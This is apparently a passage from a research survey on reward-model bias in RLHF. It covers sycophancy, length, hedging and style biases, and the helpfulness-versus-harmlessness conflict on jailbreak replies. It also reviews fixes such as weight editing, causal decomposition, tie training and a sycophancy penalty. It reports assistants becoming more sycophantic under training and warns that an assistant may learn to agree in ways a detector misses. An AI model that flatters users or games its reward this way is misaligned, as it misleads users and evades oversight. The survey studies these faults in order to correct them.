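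*One Bias After Another* kept only questions on which the reward model scored the correct answer highest when the user made no suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, five reward models favoured that answer in 24% to 63% of cases. The models could identify the correct answer, but agreement with the user outweighed correctness. These figures don't show whether human raters would have made the same choice, but Sharma and colleagues' regression suggests that some would, since agreement with the user predicted human choices even when the regression also included truthfulness.

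### Length and style

The evidence for misplaced credit is clearer for length, because researchers can vary length while holding correctness fixed. *One Bias After Another* uses a set of school mathematics problems to compare an incorrect solution of about 184 words with two correct ones, averaging 171 and 477 words. A reward model that scored only correctness would rank the shorter and longer correct solutions above the incorrect one equally often.

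None of the five reward models judged correctness separately from length. An older model chose short correct solutions no more often than chance, but usually chose long correct ones. Several newer models had the opposite bias and were more likely to choose the wrong solution when the correct one was long. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long replies, and seem to have overcorrected. Raters are unlikely to prefer a wrong solution because it is shorter, so this looks like a fault in the reward models.

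Raters probably contribute to the reward models' bias against hedging. When a correct answer began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, people missed more errors in assertive replies.

Some of the reward models' style preferences have no obvious connection to what people want. All five tended to give higher or lower scores to text that resembled the output of particular language models. The correlations averaged only about 0.1, but each reward model had some between 0.2 and 0.4 in size.

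### Helpfulness against harmlessness

Pooling helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons can give bad results even when neither group of raters is mistaken. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this by training reward models on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, the harmlessness part or both. They then gave the models pairs of replies to jailbreak prompts, with one safe reply and one harmful reply in each pair.

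They also trained models that predict a range of scores for each reply. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and fits them to the comparisons with

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other, called categorical, assigns a probability to each score on a fixed list. If a reply would win on helpfulness but lose on harmlessness, training tends to widen its range. The researchers could then score each reply cautiously, by the first percentile of its range instead of the mean.

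| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the jailbroken reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpful | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmless | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

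Predicting a range did not help by itself, and both versions preferred the jailbroken reply more often than the standard model did. The improvement came from the cautious scoring. For example, a refusal with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has a first percentile of about −0.2. A harmful answer with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5 has a first percentile of about −2.0, so it scores lower despite its higher mean.

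The method doesn't need to know which question each worker was answering, and it could also detect the conflict. In the mean-and-variance version, the replies explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined.

Workers in the helpfulness part preferred replies that complied because they were asked which reply was more helpful. Labelling each comparison with its question would separate the two standards but would not determine which should take priority. Using the first percentile makes that choice by giving the more pessimistic standard something close to a veto. The experiment measured only how the reward models scored existing replies and did not train an assistant on the cautious scores.

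### Editing a finished reward model

Once a developer has decided that a feature should count for less, the cheapest repair is to change the reward head and leave the rest of the network alone. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, do this in three steps:

1. They train a form of sparse autoencoder on the differences between preferred and rejected replies. One coordinate is reserved for each of several named attributes, such as length, confidence and sycophancy. Measured differences between replies and deliberate rewrites teach each coordinate its meaning.
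2. For each attribute, they find the direction C in which the representation h varies together with that coordinate. They then subtract part of this direction from the head's weights, w′ = w − α((w·C) / (C·C))C, choosing the strength α that changes scores most while keeping the loss of accuracy on held-out comparisons within a fixed limit.
3. For a new set of replies, they apply the edits for the attributes that seem to influence the scores most. This step doesn't use human preferences.

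With α at 1, the score no longer varies with the attribute's coordinate on the data used to find C. This can be too strong. Suppose h contains only quality and length, each with a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. C is then (0.8, 1). The edit would change the weights of a perfect head from 1 on quality and 0 on length to (0.61, −0.49), which penalises long replies. Better replies tend to be longer in this example, so the limit on lost accuracy matters because the edit removes credit they should get for quality.

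Mechanistic reward shaping, a March 2026 method from *One Bias After Another*, finds its directions differently. It averages the representations of replies that have a feature, subtracts the average for replies that lack it, and scales the difference to a unit vector p. It then removes that direction from every representation through concept erasure, which for a linear head has the same effect as editing the weights. The length direction comes from correct answers that differ mainly in wordiness, so in the two-variable example p would be (0, 1), and removing it would set the weight on length to zero without changing the weight on quality.

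Both methods reduce bias. The next table gives the average accuracy of five reward models on Liu and colleagues' three bias benchmarks, before and after the researchers combined several edits. It also includes results for an existing method that retrains the reward model.

| Benchmark | Original | Retrained | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard | 52.5 | 56.8 | 60.8 |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8 | 37.6 | 50.8 |
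| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0 | 71.6 | 73.9 |

The largest gain, on pairs where style conflicts with people's choices, only raises the reward models' accuracy from well below chance to about chance. The edits may also remove other qualities that vary with the attributes they are named after, and part of the benefit may come from that. On new data, the coordinates had an average correlation of only 0.55 with the attributes they were supposed to track. When Liu and colleagues replaced C with the autoencoder's own direction for each attribute, the gains from a single edit fell to about half a point on each benchmark.

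Mechanistic reward shaping nearly eliminated the older reward model's preference for length on *RewardBench 2*, cutting the rank correlation between length and score from 0.611 to 0.067. Average accuracy across five reward models fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length edit and stayed at 70.1% after the uncertainty edit. The statistical test counted any loss below five points as acceptable, so it can't rule out a small real drop in accuracy.

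Sycophancy was harder to remove. The edit could not reduce agreement with users' wrong answers without side effects, such as reducing agreement with their right ones. Agreeing with the user is often correct, so the direction that represents agreement overlaps with useful information.

### Changing how the reward model is trained

Developers can also add a signal for what the reward model ought to reward. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, start from the idea that a good reply contains enough information to reconstruct the prompt. They trained a decoder to do this from replies to 20,000 prompts, with four replies to each. What the four have in common is mostly the substance of an answer, while their differences in style tend to cancel out. The decoder's error, s, is then low for a reply that stays close to the prompt.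 The reward model's loss becomes

L = −log σ(Δr + kΔs)

where Δ means the value for the preferred reply minus the value for the rejected one, and k is a constant. In the ideal case, the result is an ordinary reward model's score minus k times s. This amounts to measuring one consideration, whether the reply addresses the prompt, and increasing its weight.

The decoder identified the original reply 87.7% of the time when the alternative was a longer or more flattering rewrite. Its accuracy at separating preferred replies from rejected ones was about chance (48.7%), so it adds information that the human choices lack. After the change, the RewardBench accuracy of a reward model with 9 billion parameters rose from 83.2% to 86.8%. The model had favoured the same version in about three quarters of pairs that differed mainly in length, and afterwards the split was close to even.

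Accuracy rose by 7.0 points on reasoning but fell by 1.5 on safety and 1.7 on ordinary chat. In a smaller model, safety accuracy fell by 4.2 points. Refusing a dangerous request means departing from the prompt, so the new signal counts against refusals. Lu and colleagues switched the signal off for the most extreme pairs, about 7% of the data, but this only partly solved the problem. A wrong answer on the right topic can also get a good value of s.

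Ties target irrelevant features more directly. A tie is a pair of replies that are equally good but differ in something that shouldn't matter, such as the number of emojis. If m is the difference between their scores, the loss for a tie is

L = −½[log σ(m) + log σ(−m)]

The loss on a tie is lowest, at 0.69, when the model scores both responses equally, and rises to 1.13 when the scores differ by two points. The model learns nothing from ties it already scores equally, so Moya and colleagues first train it on ordinary comparisons and then select the ties with the largest score differences.

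They tested this on a small language model with direct preference optimisation, which trains an assistant on comparisons without a separate reward model. In one task, the model recommended hotels. People's preferences were assumed to depend on price, distance and star rating, while details such as the building's age were only correlated with good hotels. The researchers reversed that correlation in the test data. Accuracy was 92.1% with 500 selected ties and 74.6% with 500 random ones. In a similar task, safer replies usually had more emojis in training and fewer in the test. Accuracy there was 68.4% with selected ties and 59.3% with random ones.

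The researchers knew which features were irrelevant because they had designed the tasks that way. With real preference data, someone would have to produce replies that differ in length or tone but are equally good, which is difficult when a longer reply also says more.

### Does the benefit survive training?

A reward model that does better on existing replies may still have flaws that emerge when it is used to train an assistant. Liu and colleagues provide the best evidence that some of the benefit of editing a reward model carries over to training. They trained two assistants by reinforcement learning, one with the original reward model and one with the edited version. Claude Sonnet 5, a separate language model, judged the results, rating quality from 1 to 10. Higher scores for verbosity and sycophancy mean more of each.

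| Assistant | Reward model | Quality | Verbosity | Sycophancy | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Before training | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

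Training with the original reward model made both assistants wordier and more sycophantic, as the theory predicts. The edit prevented most or all of this without lowering quality. However, the test used RM-Mistral-7B, the reward model that had improved most on the bias benchmarks, so the benefit may be smaller for others. The judge also did not measure whether the assistants had become less willing to agree with users who were right, so the reduction in sycophancy doesn't contradict the difficulty that *One Bias After Another* reports.

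The evidence for mechanistic reward shaping and causal decomposition comes from best-of-n sampling, which puts less pressure on a reward model than training does because the assistant doesn't change. With 64 candidate solutions to each mathematics problem, removing the length direction raised the accuracy of the selected solutions from 62.1% to 62.8%. With eight candidates, Lu and colleagues' reward model selected replies that were 3% shorter. The replies' length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 48.3% to 49.9%, but the unadjusted rate did not change. Moya and colleagues trained an assistant directly, but measured which of two given replies it favoured rather than what it wrote.

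### When raters prefer the worse reply

None of these methods can identify a bad preference. Liu and colleagues chose which attributes to edit, and a developer who adds ties about emojis has decided that emojis shouldn't matter. If raters like emojis, the ties override that preference. That may be the right decision, but it is about how much weight to give emojis, and developers would still have to make it even if the reward model separated the considerations better.

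For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues calculated the smallest change that would prevent training from making the problem worse. It subtracts a fixed amount from every reply that agrees with a mistaken user:

penalty = λ × log(average of e^(r/λ) for agreeing replies / average of e^(r/λ) for correcting replies)

If the result is negative, no penalty is needed. In the first example, where agreeing replies always score half a point more, the penalty is half a point. In the example with rare high scores, the penalty is 0.86 points when λ is 0.5, even though agreeing replies score lower on average. With this penalty, the assistant agrees with mistaken users 30% of the time, as it did before training, and otherwise stays as close as possible to the result of ordinary RLHF.

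Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty in training, though they cite earlier work in which subtracting a similar signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling. The penalty also requires a system that detects when a user is wrong and when a reply agrees with them. Agreement is often implicit, as when a reply accepts the premise of a question without comment. An assistant trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.
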